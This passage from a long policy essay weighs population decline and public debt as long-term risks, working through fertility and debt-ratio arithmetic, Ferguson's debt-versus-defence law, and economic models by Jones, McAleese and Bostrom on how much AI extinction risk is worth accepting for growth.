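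They developed this case in their 2025 book *After the Spike* and in a chapter published the same year, *Depopulation and Longtermism*. The case holds even if fertility eventually rises, because a few centuries of low fertility would be enough to slow or prevent whatever progress a larger population would have made, unless AI took over much of the research.

### Would high-fertility groups take over?

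The generation arithmetic applies one birth rate to everyone, but some groups have many more children than others. Jones cites the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If such groups keep growing while the rest of the population shrinks, they will eventually become the majority, and the total population will rise again. Hanson expects this to happen with insular religious groups such as the Amish.

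Suppose that 10 million people average four children per woman, while the other 10 billion average 1.5. If all the children born into the smaller group stay in it, the two groups will be the same size after about seven generations, with roughly 900 million people each. Humanity will by then have shrunk by four-fifths, but it will be growing again.

If half of the children left, however, the group would keep only two children per woman and would slowly shrink. To grow, a group needs the number of children per woman, multiplied by the share who stay, to exceed about 2.1. A group averaging 2.5 children must keep 84 per cent of them, while one averaging seven could lose two-thirds and still grow.

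Spears and Geruso doubt that any group will pass this test for long. They tracked 16 groups in India, divided by religion, education and region, and fertility was falling in all of them. High fertility used to mean six children and now often means 2.5. Studies of families also show that people only weakly inherit their parents' tendency to have many children. In populations that average fewer than three children, differences between families raise the overall fertility rate by about 4 per cent, which would lift a rate of 1.5 to 1.56. In one simulation, even a group with consistently very high fertility needed around seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population.

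These are good reasons not to expect a recovery in the next two or three hundred years, but much weaker reasons to think humanity could die out. Seven centuries is only about half the time extinction would take at 1.5 children per woman, and only one group anywhere has to stay above replacement. If everyone else kept shrinking for all seven centuries, about four million of them would be left, so the population might fall very far before it recovered.

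### Can anyone forecast births for centuries?

The evidence that low fertility lasts is fairly strong, though limited. Spears and Geruso found 27 countries with reliable records in which women in some generation born since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lifetimes. The average had not risen back above 2 in any of these countries. Fertility has been falling in France since the 1700s. Spears and Geruso also cite a statistical forecast that gives a 90 per cent chance of worldwide fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

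But all 27 countries went through much the same changes at about the same time, so they are not 27 independent tests. And a forecast based on past births can't account for an unprecedented social change. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, accuses *After the Spike* of dismissing the possibility that future generations might want different things. That seems unfair to their chapter, which allows a 10 per cent chance of reversal and says that nobody can be sure. But it is a reasonable warning about reading their graphs, which show a smooth line across several hundred years.

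Spears and Geruso reply that uncertainty does not bring births back up. They find no force that would settle the average at two children. A couple can choose to have two, but nobody chooses the average for the world. Parents also bear most of the burden of raising a child, while everybody benefits from the child's ideas. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick agree that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1. They write "We do not know" about whether today's very low rates will recover, but their best guess is a small rebound as women who delayed having children have them later.

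They also point out that children come in whole numbers, so small changes in family decisions can change the average a lot. If half of all women have one child fewer, the average drops from 1.8 to 1.3. To raise it from 1.5 to 2.1, six women in ten would need to have one more child, which is a large change in behaviour but well within what people did two generations ago.

### Could governments raise the birth rate?

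No government has yet brought lifetime births per woman back to replacement after they fell well below it. Aris reports that in Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, the yearly fertility rate fell from 1.24 to a record low of 0.87 in a decade. The government committed almost 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. Immigration can help a single country, but it can't add to the world's population.

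Spears and Geruso think the problem is hard partly because nobody knows why fertility is falling almost everywhere. They compare the study of depopulation to climate science fifty years ago, when researchers could measure the trend but had no practical remedy. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern, since births are now falling fastest in poor and middle-income countries and among less educated women. They suggest that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

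Policy might still raise fertility. Governments have mostly offered payments that cover a small part of the cost of a child, and their reasons to try something larger will grow stronger. They could also resort to coercion. Spears and Geruso warn that attempts to force people to have children, or not to have them, have wrecked lives without clearly changing fertility much. A desperate government might try it anyway, and the resulting loss of freedom would be a harm of population decline that no projection includes.

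Delay could matter too. Jones imagines a planner who chooses the best birth rate for each generation and its descendants. If the planner acts early, population and incomes both grow without limit. If the planner waits too long, the best choice is to let the population keep shrinking, because knowledge per person is already so high that one more child's ideas would add almost nothing. Jones calculates that it becomes too late when productivity growth drops below about 0.1 per cent a year. On the harder-ideas figures used above, that would take about 130 years.

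This trap is not necessarily permanent, because the planner in the model could still raise the birth rate. The planner no longer wants to, given how the model weighs income against family size, but people with other values could choose differently. Jones says his results are "not a forecast".

### Would a smaller population be better off?

Some researchers, including Marois and Lutz (2026) in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, think that low fertility may do good. Parents with fewer children can spend more on educating each one, and a smaller population needs less land and fuel. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2025), in *The Debate over Falling Fertility*, call the implications for humanity's future "rather ambiguous".

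Population decline would come too late to relieve climate change. Countries hope to stop adding carbon dioxide to the air within a few decades, and most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. Even in the low-birth-rate scenario, Wood Mackenzie projects about 700 million more people in 2060 than now. A smaller population could still leave more room for forests and wildlife in later centuries, which anyone who gives weight to other species should count as a gain.

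Education could make up for a smaller population for a while. Jones doubts that it could indefinitely, because every child starts with no knowledge and has only so many years to learn. If every generation spends 16 years in school, each will be well educated but no better educated than the last.

A smaller population also wouldn't become much richer by inheriting more buildings and machines per head. By Jones's figures, these wear out by at least 3 to 5 per cent a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent or less, so the extra capital would need replacing long before it had much effect.

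Critics also question who pays for the research. Nater (2025) writes in *Population collapse?* that Spears's research centre began with a 10 million dollar grant from Elon Musk, who has called low birth rates possibly the biggest threat to civilisation. Nater's essay appears on the website of Population Connection, which has campaigned against population growth for decades. Readers have some reason to check both sides' claims, but the birth records are public and do not depend on either side's interests.

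Ageing is the most certain harm, and it comes first. When each generation is smaller than the last, fewer workers support more retired people. This strains pensions and health services long before the total population is small, and the strain depends heavily on the exact fertility rate. Spears and Geruso describe the difference between Japan's 1.4 and America's 1.7 as massive for welfare systems, although both rates lead to a similar number of people in the long run. If fertility held steady, the ratio of old to young people would eventually stop rising, even while the population kept shrinking.

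### Is low fertility the most probable extinction risk?

Some people debating this work have called below-replacement fertility perhaps the most probable extinction risk. They argue that other routes to extinction require an accident, a war or a new technology, whereas this one requires only that people keep behaving as most already do. Anyone who expects fertility to recover should be able to say what would cause it.

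The trend would have to last for about 1,300 years, though, and the chance of that depends on how likely a lasting reversal is in any given century. If a reversal has a 10 per cent chance each century, there is about a 25 per cent chance of none in thirteen centuries. At 30 per cent a century, the chance of none falls to 1 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is about 1 in 8,000. Nobody knows which figure is right. The claim is not absurd, since 25 per cent is higher than Ord's estimate for AI, but Ord's estimate covers one century and the 25 per cent figure covers thirteen. Low fertility alone has practically no chance of causing extinction by 2100.

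Reversals may also become more likely as the population falls. If modern life keeps births low, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect, then low births depend on cities, universities, large employers and reliable contraception. A world of a few million people could hardly maintain all of these, so the decline would tend to remove its own cause well before the last generation. Recovering this way would be miserable, but humanity would not go extinct. High-fertility groups could also reverse the decline, and the chance that all of them disappear must be smaller than the chance that average fertility stays low.

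These answers don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. If the only groups that kept growing were hostile to science and personal freedom, humanity would continue but might lose much of its potential, which could count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. But that would require such groups to pass on their values for centuries while growing from millions to billions, which is doubtful given the evidence that children often leave them.

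### Would the damage be permanent?

A population that has shrunk can grow again. If a population of 350 million averaged three children per woman, it would reach 10 billion after nine or ten generations, a little under 300 years. With modern medicine and five children per woman, the world average in 1950, it would take about four generations. No physical obstacle prevents such a recovery, whereas humanity could not recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI.

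The most likely lasting harm is therefore a slow, recoverable loss, with a long period of ageing followed by perhaps several centuries of slower progress. Near-total stagnation is a plausible bad case, particularly if knowledge decays or people in the surviving culture have little interest in new ideas. Extinction from low births alone is a remote possibility for the next millennium. A small population could still make another disaster more likely to cause extinction, so depopulation matters more as a risk factor than as a direct hazard.

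Of the three invented risks, population decline still looks most like B, the certain, slow loss, in the version that eventually ends. It might last several centuries rather than one, and under Jones's equations the loss of income could be well above B's 10 per cent. But most of that is what Davies calls a virtual loss. In the harder-ideas example, people 300 years from now would have 29 per cent less than they could have had, but would still be almost twice as rich as people today. The people who are never born would count as a further loss only on some views of what future lives are worth.

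## How much lasting harm could public debt do?

A debt crisis can ruin a country within a few years, while population decline would take centuries to do the most harm. But countries have usually recovered from debt crises, so the case for treating debt as a threat to civilisation depends mainly on the wars and political upheavals that a crisis could cause.

### What makes a debt ratio rise

Three things determine how a government's debt ratio changes from one year to the next:

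next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

The primary deficit is government spending excluding interest, minus revenue, as a share of national output. Interest increases the debt, and growth increases the size of the economy that supports it. The interest and growth rates should either both include inflation or both exclude it.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, expects US government debt to reach 120 per cent of output in 2036. With 5 per cent interest, 4 per cent economic growth and a primary deficit of 2 per cent of output, a government with that much debt would owe 120 × 1.05 ÷ 1.04 + 2, or about 123 per cent of output, a year later. The table shows the debt ratio after 30 years.

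| | Interest 5%, growth 4% | Interest 3%, growth 4% |
|---|---|---|
| No primary deficit | 160% | 90% |
| Primary deficit of 2% | 229% | 142% |

When the interest rate is below the growth rate, a government can run the same primary deficit for ever and its debt ratio will eventually level off, in this example at 208 per cent. When the interest rate is above the growth rate, the same deficit would make the ratio rise without limit, and the government would need a primary surplus of about 1.2 per cent of output just to keep the ratio at 120 per cent.

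The interest rate also depends partly on the debt. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, estimates that each percentage-point rise in the debt ratio raises long-term rates by 0.015 points, according to UA.News' *CBO chief estimates US needs 5–6% real GDP growth to stabilize debt*. By that estimate, a 75-point rise in the ratio would add 1.1 points to the interest rate, more than half the difference between the two columns.

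### Where debt is heading

CBO's long-term projection, based on its February 2026 forecast, shows American federal debt rising from about 99 per cent of output in 2025 to 129 per cent in 2040 and 175 per cent in 2056. These figures, which exclude money that one part of the government owes another, come from *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, a summary by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

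The projection already looks optimistic about interest rates. CBO assumed that the government would pay an average of 4.1 per cent on ten-year bonds in 2026, but by September the rate was 5.2 per cent. If rates stay about one point above its forecast, CBO expects debt to reach 222 per cent of output in 2056 and the economy to be 3 per cent smaller than in the main projection, according to *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release from the Senate Budget Committee's senior Democrat. Almost all of the extra borrowing would go on interest. In CBO's figures for 2056, reported in Hindustan Times' *US debt hits $40 trillion*, the total deficit is 4.9 points larger, but the primary deficit, which excludes interest, is only 0.4 points larger.

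A 3 per cent loss after 30 years is roughly one or two years' growth, far from a collapse. But this estimate covers gradual damage and assumes that investors keep lending at only slightly higher rates. CBO does not predict when they might stop.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty, put global public debt at just under 94 per cent of output in 2025. In an IMF article, *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) expect it to pass 100 per cent by 2030. The IMF (2026) thinks it could be near 117 per cent within three years in a bad but plausible case. The record is 132 per cent, reached just after the Second World War (Reuters, *IMF sounds alarm about high global public debt*, 2025).

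The world's primary deficit is about 3.3 per cent of output, and cutting it to 2.6 per cent would hold the ratio of debt to output steady this year. The world can run a primary deficit without raising that ratio only because its economy still grows faster than the average interest rate on its debt. This advantage is shrinking, and Dabla-Norris and Valdes find that in a growing number of countries the interest rate on new debt is already higher than expected growth.

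Ageing raises the primary deficit through pensions and health care, and slows growth by shrinking the workforce. Ámbito's *El Tesoro de EEUU deberá gastar u$s20 billones en intereses de deuda* reports that CBO expects US spending on social benefits to rise from 3.7 trillion dollars in 2026 to 6.1 trillion in 2036. Rodrigo Valdes, who runs the IMF's fiscal department, also mentions defence and climate change as fiscal pressures in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026).

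### How debt crises end

A government with too much debt can default, let inflation reduce the debt's real value, cut spending and raise taxes, or wait for the economy to grow. Most governments combine these. In *Ferguson's Law* (2025), the historian Niall Ferguson describes examples of each.

The Spanish crown defaulted on part of its debt eight times between 1557 and 1662. It usually did so by swapping short-term loans for long-term bonds, so it still owed its lenders money and its interest bill kept growing. By 1687, interest on these bonds took 87 per cent of the revenues of Castile, the richest part of the kingdom.

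Britain used inflation to reduce its debt after the Second World War, when the debt exceeded 250 per cent of output. Governments kept interest rates artificially low with controls on prices, capital and foreign exchange, and savers bore much of the cost. The United States would find this harder, because its debt falls due after about six years on average, and lenders who expected inflation would demand higher rates when they renewed their loans. By contrast, more than 40 per cent of British debt between the wars had no repayment date or took the form of annuities.

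Austerity can fail if the economy shrinks as fast as the government saves. Britain cut its defence budget sharply after the First World War, yet its debt ratio rose from 109 per cent in 1918 to nearly 200 per cent in 1934, partly because prices were falling. Greece is having more success. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, reports IMF figures showing Greek debt falling from 146.6 per cent of output in 2025 to 111.1 per cent in 2031, helped by large primary surpluses.

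Growth is the least painful remedy. Britain's debt peaked at 173 per cent of output in 1822, and industrialisation and regular budget surpluses took until 1913 to reduce the annual interest bill from 7.9 per cent of output to 0.8 per cent. Swagel thinks that if interest rates are between 4 and 5 per cent, the American economy would need to grow by 5 or 6 per cent a year after inflation to stabilise the debt by growth alone. It grew at 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Ferguson sees a "productivity miracle", perhaps from AI, as the only plausible way to bring interest payments back below defence spending without reforming pensions and health care.

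Abhi Gupta, an economist at The Budget Lab, says in Marketplace's *What happens to the deficit and national debt* (2026) that moderate, consistent deficit cuts would be enough to stabilise the debt ratio. If he is right, much of the expected loss from American debt could be prevented, and the main obstacle is getting Congress to agree. The IMF (2026) also wants governments with the greatest risks to act before investors force a more painful adjustment.

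### How much crises cost, and for how long

Banking crises often accompany defaults, because banks hold a lot of government debt. *Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, covers 100 banking crises. Income per person took an average of eight years to return to its pre-crisis level, with a median of six and a half. *The Social Costs of Sovereign Default*, by Farah-Yacoub and colleagues, covers more than two hundred defaults since 1815. Within three years, income per person in the defaulting countries had fallen about 8.5 per cent behind that of comparable countries.

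If income falls by a tenth and then climbs steadily back over eight years, the total loss is about 40 per cent of one year's income. This is close to the loss from the likely but brief hypothetical Risk C, which took away half a year's welfare if it happened.

The calculation leaves out the growth that would have happened anyway. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would have been 17 per cent larger after eight years. If it instead spends those years getting back to its old level, and then grows at its old rate, it will be permanently about 15 per cent poorer than it would have been.

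A single country that defaults has a good chance of catching up, because a default destroys no factories or knowledge and the rest of the world keeps inventing things. If the largest economies all failed together, research might suffer everywhere. Even then, the failure would most likely only delay the world's progress by some years. That would do great harm to the people living through it, but over a thousand years it would matter much less than a permanent end to progress.

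### Do great powers fall when interest exceeds defence?

Ferguson argues that debt can not only make a country poorer for a while but also end its status as a great power. By his law, a great power runs this risk when it spends more on servicing its debt than on defence. A government cannot cut interest payments without defaulting, and it loses votes if it cuts pensions, so it cuts the armed forces. Rivals notice the weakness and become bolder, while arguments over who should pay divide the country.

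The United States began spending more on interest than on defence in 2024, when interest took 3.1 per cent of output and defence 3.0 per cent. In the 2026 financial year, net interest exceeded $1 trillion, according to UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026*, while defence cost $917 billion, according to Infostart's *2 000 000 000 000 dollár* (2026). Ámbito reports projections of about $2.5 trillion for interest and $1.1 trillion for defence in 2036.

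Britain between the wars is the most worrying precedent. Its interest payments exceeded its defence spending from 1920 until 1937, and were more than twice as large in 1933. The Treasury resisted rearmament because it feared for the country's finances, and Britain then failed to deter Hitler. If a better-armed Britain could have deterred him, debt contributed to a war that killed tens of millions of people. But Ferguson also mentions the public's horror of another war and a shortage of skilled workers as obstacles to rearmament. When Britain borrowed £400 million to rearm in 1937, no debt crisis followed. It could probably have borrowed sooner, so ministers' fear of debt may have done more harm than the debt itself.

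Ferguson's other cases give the law mixed support.

| Power | Debt service and defence | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | 2.7 times as much on debt in 1875 | Default that year; foreign creditors later controlled major taxes | Yes |
| France before the Revolution | 43% of spending on debt in 1780, 25% on the War Department | Payments suspended in 1788, revolution in 1789 | Yes, though France soon dominated Europe |
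| Austria-Hungary | More on debt in most years from 1867 | Poorly equipped in the First World War, then broke up | Yes |
| Habsburg Spain | More on debt from 1575 to 1583 | Lost Portugal and the Netherlands in the 1640s | Doubtful |
| Britain, 18th century | More on debt for most of the century, by one estimate | Overtook France, but lost its American colonies | Mostly not |
| Britain, 1818–54 | Over half of spending on debt | Expanded its empire | No |
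| United States, 1920s | More on debt | Later became a superpower | No |
| Germany, 1893–1913 | About a tenth as much on debt as on the military | Defeat and revolution in 1918 | No |

Spain is weak evidence that public debt causes decline, because its great defeats came before interest overwhelmed its revenues. Its armed forces took an average of 75 per cent of government spending between 1556 and 1659, when it suffered those defeats, so debt service cannot have averaged more than a quarter. Long wars could have caused both the debts and the decline.

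Comparing Britain with France suggests that spending more on debt than on defence matters less than Ferguson thinks. In 1792 Britain spent 55 per cent of its budget on debt and 37 per cent on its army and navy, much like France shortly before the Revolution. But Britain could borrow at interest rates about 2.4 percentage points lower, and its people tolerated their taxes better. A government's reputation with lenders and taxpayers seems to be a better guide to its prospects than whether its debt spending exceeds its military spending.

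A country can also satisfy Ferguson's law again by making its finances worse. Fortune (2026) describes an American proposal to spend an extra half a trillion dollars a year on defence. This would add to the debt, but it would also lift defence spending well above the 2026 interest bill, so the United States would satisfy the law for a while.

Ferguson accepts several of these difficulties. He calls the line an indicator, acknowledges that countries can cross back, and points out that every great power was on the safe side of it in 1913, a year before they went to war. His evidence supports only the weaker claim that heavy debt is a risk factor because it limits what a government can do in an emergency.

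### Who bears the loss?

The decline of one great power is not necessarily a loss to humanity. The Dutch gained from Spain's decline, and the English and French later gained from the Dutch retreat. Default also has winners and losers, on a smaller scale. If a government fails to repay a £1,000 bond, the lender loses £1,000 that taxpayers no longer have to pay. Inflation similarly transfers wealth from savers to borrowers. Most of the money in a debt crisis is transferred rather than lost, and the real losses come from the unemployment, bank failures and abandoned investment that follow.

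This is a good reason to rank debt below dangers that destroy lives directly, and the World Economic Forum's respondents ranked it 16th or 17th out of 33. But redistribution does harm when the losers are poor. Dabla-Norris and Valdes report that low-income countries already spend more than 15 per cent of their tax revenue on interest, and some of that money would otherwise pay for clinics and schools.

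It is also somewhat reassuring that Britain recovered from its debts of 1822 and 1947, and that the world recovered from its record debt after the Second World War. But a crisis in several of the largest economies at once would be unprecedented. Valdes warns that when major economies overspend, their higher interest rates raise borrowing costs in other countries. Even so, such a crisis would probably end in some mixture of default, inflation and austerity.

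Over centuries, debt matters mainly through war, political breakdown and states too weak to deal with other disasters. Ord puts total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and attributes a tenth of that to war between great powers. As a rough calculation, if debt caused a tenth of the danger from such wars, its share would be about 1 in 600, somewhat above the 1 in 1,000 he gives for climate change.

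The second tenth is an invented figure, and debt may not even make war more likely overall. Ferguson finds that Dutch cities gradually turned against offensive wars as investors there came to prefer safe interest payments. But he also thinks that Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia may have been more willing to risk war in 1914 because they could not afford the arms race much longer.

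## How do the three risks affect one another?

The size of each risk depends partly on the other two, so one seldom gets worse while the others stay the same. An ageing population pushes up public debt, a government deep in debt has more reason to want AI quickly, and AI that worked well could relieve the problems of both ageing and debt.

### Ageing raises debt

The evidence is strongest for the link from ageing to debt. AEI, a free-market research institute, summarises Congressional Budget Office projections in which spending on pensions and the main health programmes rises from 11.9 per cent of American output in 2026 to 15.5 per cent. Payroll taxes and premiums already fall short of the cost of Social Security and Medicare by 2.7 per cent of output, and the shortfall is projected to average 5.2 per cent between 2047 and 2056.

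If the interest rate is one percentage point above the growth rate, as in the earlier debt example, an extra deficit of 2.5 per cent of output every year for 30 years would add about 86 percentage points to the debt ratio. The actual gap opens gradually, so it would add less than that by 2056. Some of it also comes from more expensive health care, which would strain the budget even if the population were young. Ageing also slows growth, and CBO expects slow growth in the number of workers to offset some of the gains from AI.

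The effect of debt on births is much less clear. A government with a large interest bill has less to spend on parents, but payments to parents have barely changed lifetime births.

### Musk on AI as threat and cure

Debt can strengthen the case for building AI fast. In February 2026 Elon Musk told the Dwarkesh Podcast that only AI and robots could solve America's debt, and that without them the country was "1000% going to go bankrupt". He said his work cutting government spending was meant to gain time until the technology was ready. In the same interview he said that humans would not control the technology once it was vastly more intelligent than they were, and that the best they could do was try to give it the right values.

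This position is consistent. The gamble on AI might make sense if bankruptcy were certain and AI merely risky, but bankruptcy is far from certain. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* (Ma, 2026) points out that the United States borrows in its own currency, which makes outright default less likely. The Budget Lab's Abhi Gupta thinks moderate, consistent deficit cuts would stabilise the debt ratio without robots. Musk also runs companies that sell AI and robots. He expects his remedy to make output grow faster than the money supply, which would lower prices and make existing debts harder to repay.

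Others besides Musk hope for a painless remedy. Fortune (2026) describes AI as a proposed "escape hatch" for politicians who will not raise taxes or cut benefits. Lawder and Cowan of Reuters report that the Trump administration has used AI-driven growth to argue for lower interest rates. Labour shortages create a similar pressure, because a country short of nurses and taxpayers has obvious uses for machines that can do the work.

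Debt or ageing could plausibly lead a government to relax its rules on AI, though nothing above shows that either has done so yet. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a risky technology would be harder to slow in a world that was suffering and desperate for solutions. He was writing about climate change, but the same could be true of a country that could no longer pay its pensions.

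### How much could AI help public finances?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would make the economy about 1 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. Musk expects double-digit growth within a few years. At 10 per cent a year, the economy would grow to 2.6 times its starting size in ten years.

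Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, model a rise in productivity of a kind that happens once in a generation. An ordinary boom of that size could cut the annual deficit from about 6 per cent of output to about 2 per cent. They then consider five ways in which an AI boom might differ:

- People live longer and draw their pensions for longer.
- Workers who lose their jobs need income support.
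- Income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes less.
- Interest rates rise.
- An AI arms race pushes up defence spending.

Together these could cancel more than half of the gain, leaving a deficit above 4 per cent. Longer lives would be a medical success, but they would also raise the population's average age and increase the country's debt.

Yale University's Budget Lab similarly found that the debt ratio levels off in its most optimistic scenario, which combines strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that keeping debt at its present level would also require holding federal spending steady. In later modelling, the Lab found that an AI boom would help the budget only to a limited extent under current tax policies (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's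 deficit problem*, 2026).

Faster growth can raise the interest rates that governments pay on their debt. If AI makes new factories and data centres more profitable, firms will borrow more to build them and compete with the government for savers' money. CBO (2026) already projects that rates will stay above their average for the past decade, partly because of higher debt and faster productivity growth.

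In the earlier debt example, a primary deficit of 2 per cent took the debt ratio from 120 to 229 per cent over 30 years. If AI raised growth from 4 to 5 per cent and the interest rate stayed at 5 per cent, the ratio would reach only 180 per cent. If the interest rate also rose to 6 per cent, the ratio would again reach about 229 per cent. Faster growth would then help only by bringing in more tax or reducing the need for spending.

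### Replacing missing workers and researchers

AI could reduce the economic harm from falling births. In Jones's population model, progress slows as the number of researchers falls. But Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that this may no longer hold once machines can produce ideas.

The expected harm from population decline depends on what happens with AI. If misaligned AI kills everyone this century, low birth rates can do no further damage. If AI takes over most research and remains under control, fewer people need not mean fewer ideas. Population decline would do most of its economic harm in futures where AI stalls. In the earlier example where ideas get harder to find, a shrinking population cost people 29 per cent of their income after 300 years. If AI had a one in three chance of stalling, and population decline did not reduce income otherwise, the expected loss would be just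 under 10 per cent. This discount applies only to income, since successful AI would not by itself make the population any larger.

A country that used AI to fill every vacancy left by a shrinking workforce would also move closer to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In a 2024 economics journal paper, Jones uses a simple model to ask how much extinction risk is worth taking for the great wealth AI could bring. People in the model choose how many years to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

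The answer depends on how much people gain from getting richer. Jones uses a standard formula for the value of a year of life, with death set at zero:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption per person, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant ū makes life better than death. When γ is 1, the last term becomes the logarithm of c, and utility can rise without limit. When γ is above 1, the last term is negative and approaches zero as people get richer, so utility never exceeds ū, however much they consume.

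It is worth using the AI for another year as long as:

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, people should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

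If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, the formula gives the value of a year of life as 7c − 1, where c is consumption. This value reaches ten when consumption is 1.57 times today's level, which takes 4.5 years. By then people have accepted a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

| γ | Consumption when people should stop | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
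| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, people should stop when the value of a year of life reached five. That value is already six, so at that risk they should never start, whatever γ is.

In a second version, people take the whole risk at once in return for faster growth from then on. The next table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

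| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Someone who already has plenty of money may still want another hundred years of life. The high figures also depend on whether AI would extend life that much, which is a separate question.

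Jones leaves out two considerations that would favour more caution. People could wait, or spend money on safety, until the risk was lower. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to include pauses. His first published results contained a coding error, and in the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

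### How population decline and debt change the gamble

How much AI risk is worth taking also depends on what would happen without AI. Jones assumes that consumption would keep growing at 2 per cent a year. If a shrinking population stopped growth instead, the acceptable one-off risk under his equations would rise from 4.9 to 12.2 per cent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 7.0 per cent when γ is 3. An immediate stop is an extreme assumption, because growth would take many decades to fade. But Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI lies between the two figures for γ = 2, so at that value someone's view of population decline could determine whether they thought the risk worth taking.

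Debt could have a similar effect by making people poorer. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and so should accept more risk. In his first version, an AI with a 2 per cent yearly risk was not worth using at all. It would become worth using after consumption fell by about a seventh if γ is 2, or by 8 per cent if γ is 3. The 8 per cent fall is close to the loss of income that follows a typical default, but this calculation treats the loss as permanent, whereas countries can catch up after a default.

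### Is it safer to wait?

Supporters of delaying advanced AI say researchers need more time to make it safe. Critics reply that the world stays exposed to other dangers while it waits. McAleese tries to compare these arguments by separating state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of an AI far more intelligent than any human.

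McAleese guesses that such an AI, if built in 2022, would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the existential risk from nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 percentage points a year. By those figures, delaying the AI by a year removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

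Other new technologies weaken the argument for delay, because a well-behaved AI might help to prevent the disasters they could cause. McAleese adds up Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other risks people might create, and gets about 8 per cent this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, far less than the one point he assumes a year of safety research would remove. Delay would stop being worthwhile if research were less than about a twelfth as productive as he assumes. His estimate is very uncertain, so the argument depends heavily on whether safety research is making progress.

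Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a more general argument against stopping technological development. If existing technology carries any yearly risk, a world that stops developing will eventually have a catastrophe. Faster progress shortens the dangerous period, and a richer society will also pay more for safety. However, their main result requires all technologies to speed up together, including the protective ones, so speeding up AI alone could still raise the total risk. They also find that if the danger comes from inventing each new technology, rather than from its continued existence, making the same inventions sooner may not reduce the risk at all. AI fits this second case better than nuclear weapons do.

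*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a different case for speed, based on the 170,000 people who die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If superintelligence raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, people now alive would live longer on average even if it had a 97 per cent chance of killing them all. If it added only 20 years, they would live longer on average only if that chance were no higher than 33 per cent.

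Bostrom still recommends waiting in many cases. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in his basic model is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is more than nine years. Bostrom counts only people who already exist in these results and leaves future generations to later work. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

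Population decline gives little reason to hurry AI development, since most of its harm would build up over centuries. Debt is more urgent, but governments have other ways to control it. Neither problem could justify accepting even one extra percentage point of extinction risk to get AI ten years sooner, unless waiting would cause a much larger disaster.

### Could debt make AI harder to govern?

CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that high debt leaves a government with less room to borrow in an emergency and increases risks to national security. High debt could also make it harder for a government to control AI. In a debt crisis, it might have little attention to spare for AI, and it would be reluctant to slow down an industry whose taxes it badly needed. The cost of regulation is unlikely to be the main problem, because supervising a few AI companies would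 be cheap compared with an annual interest bill of over a trillion dollars.

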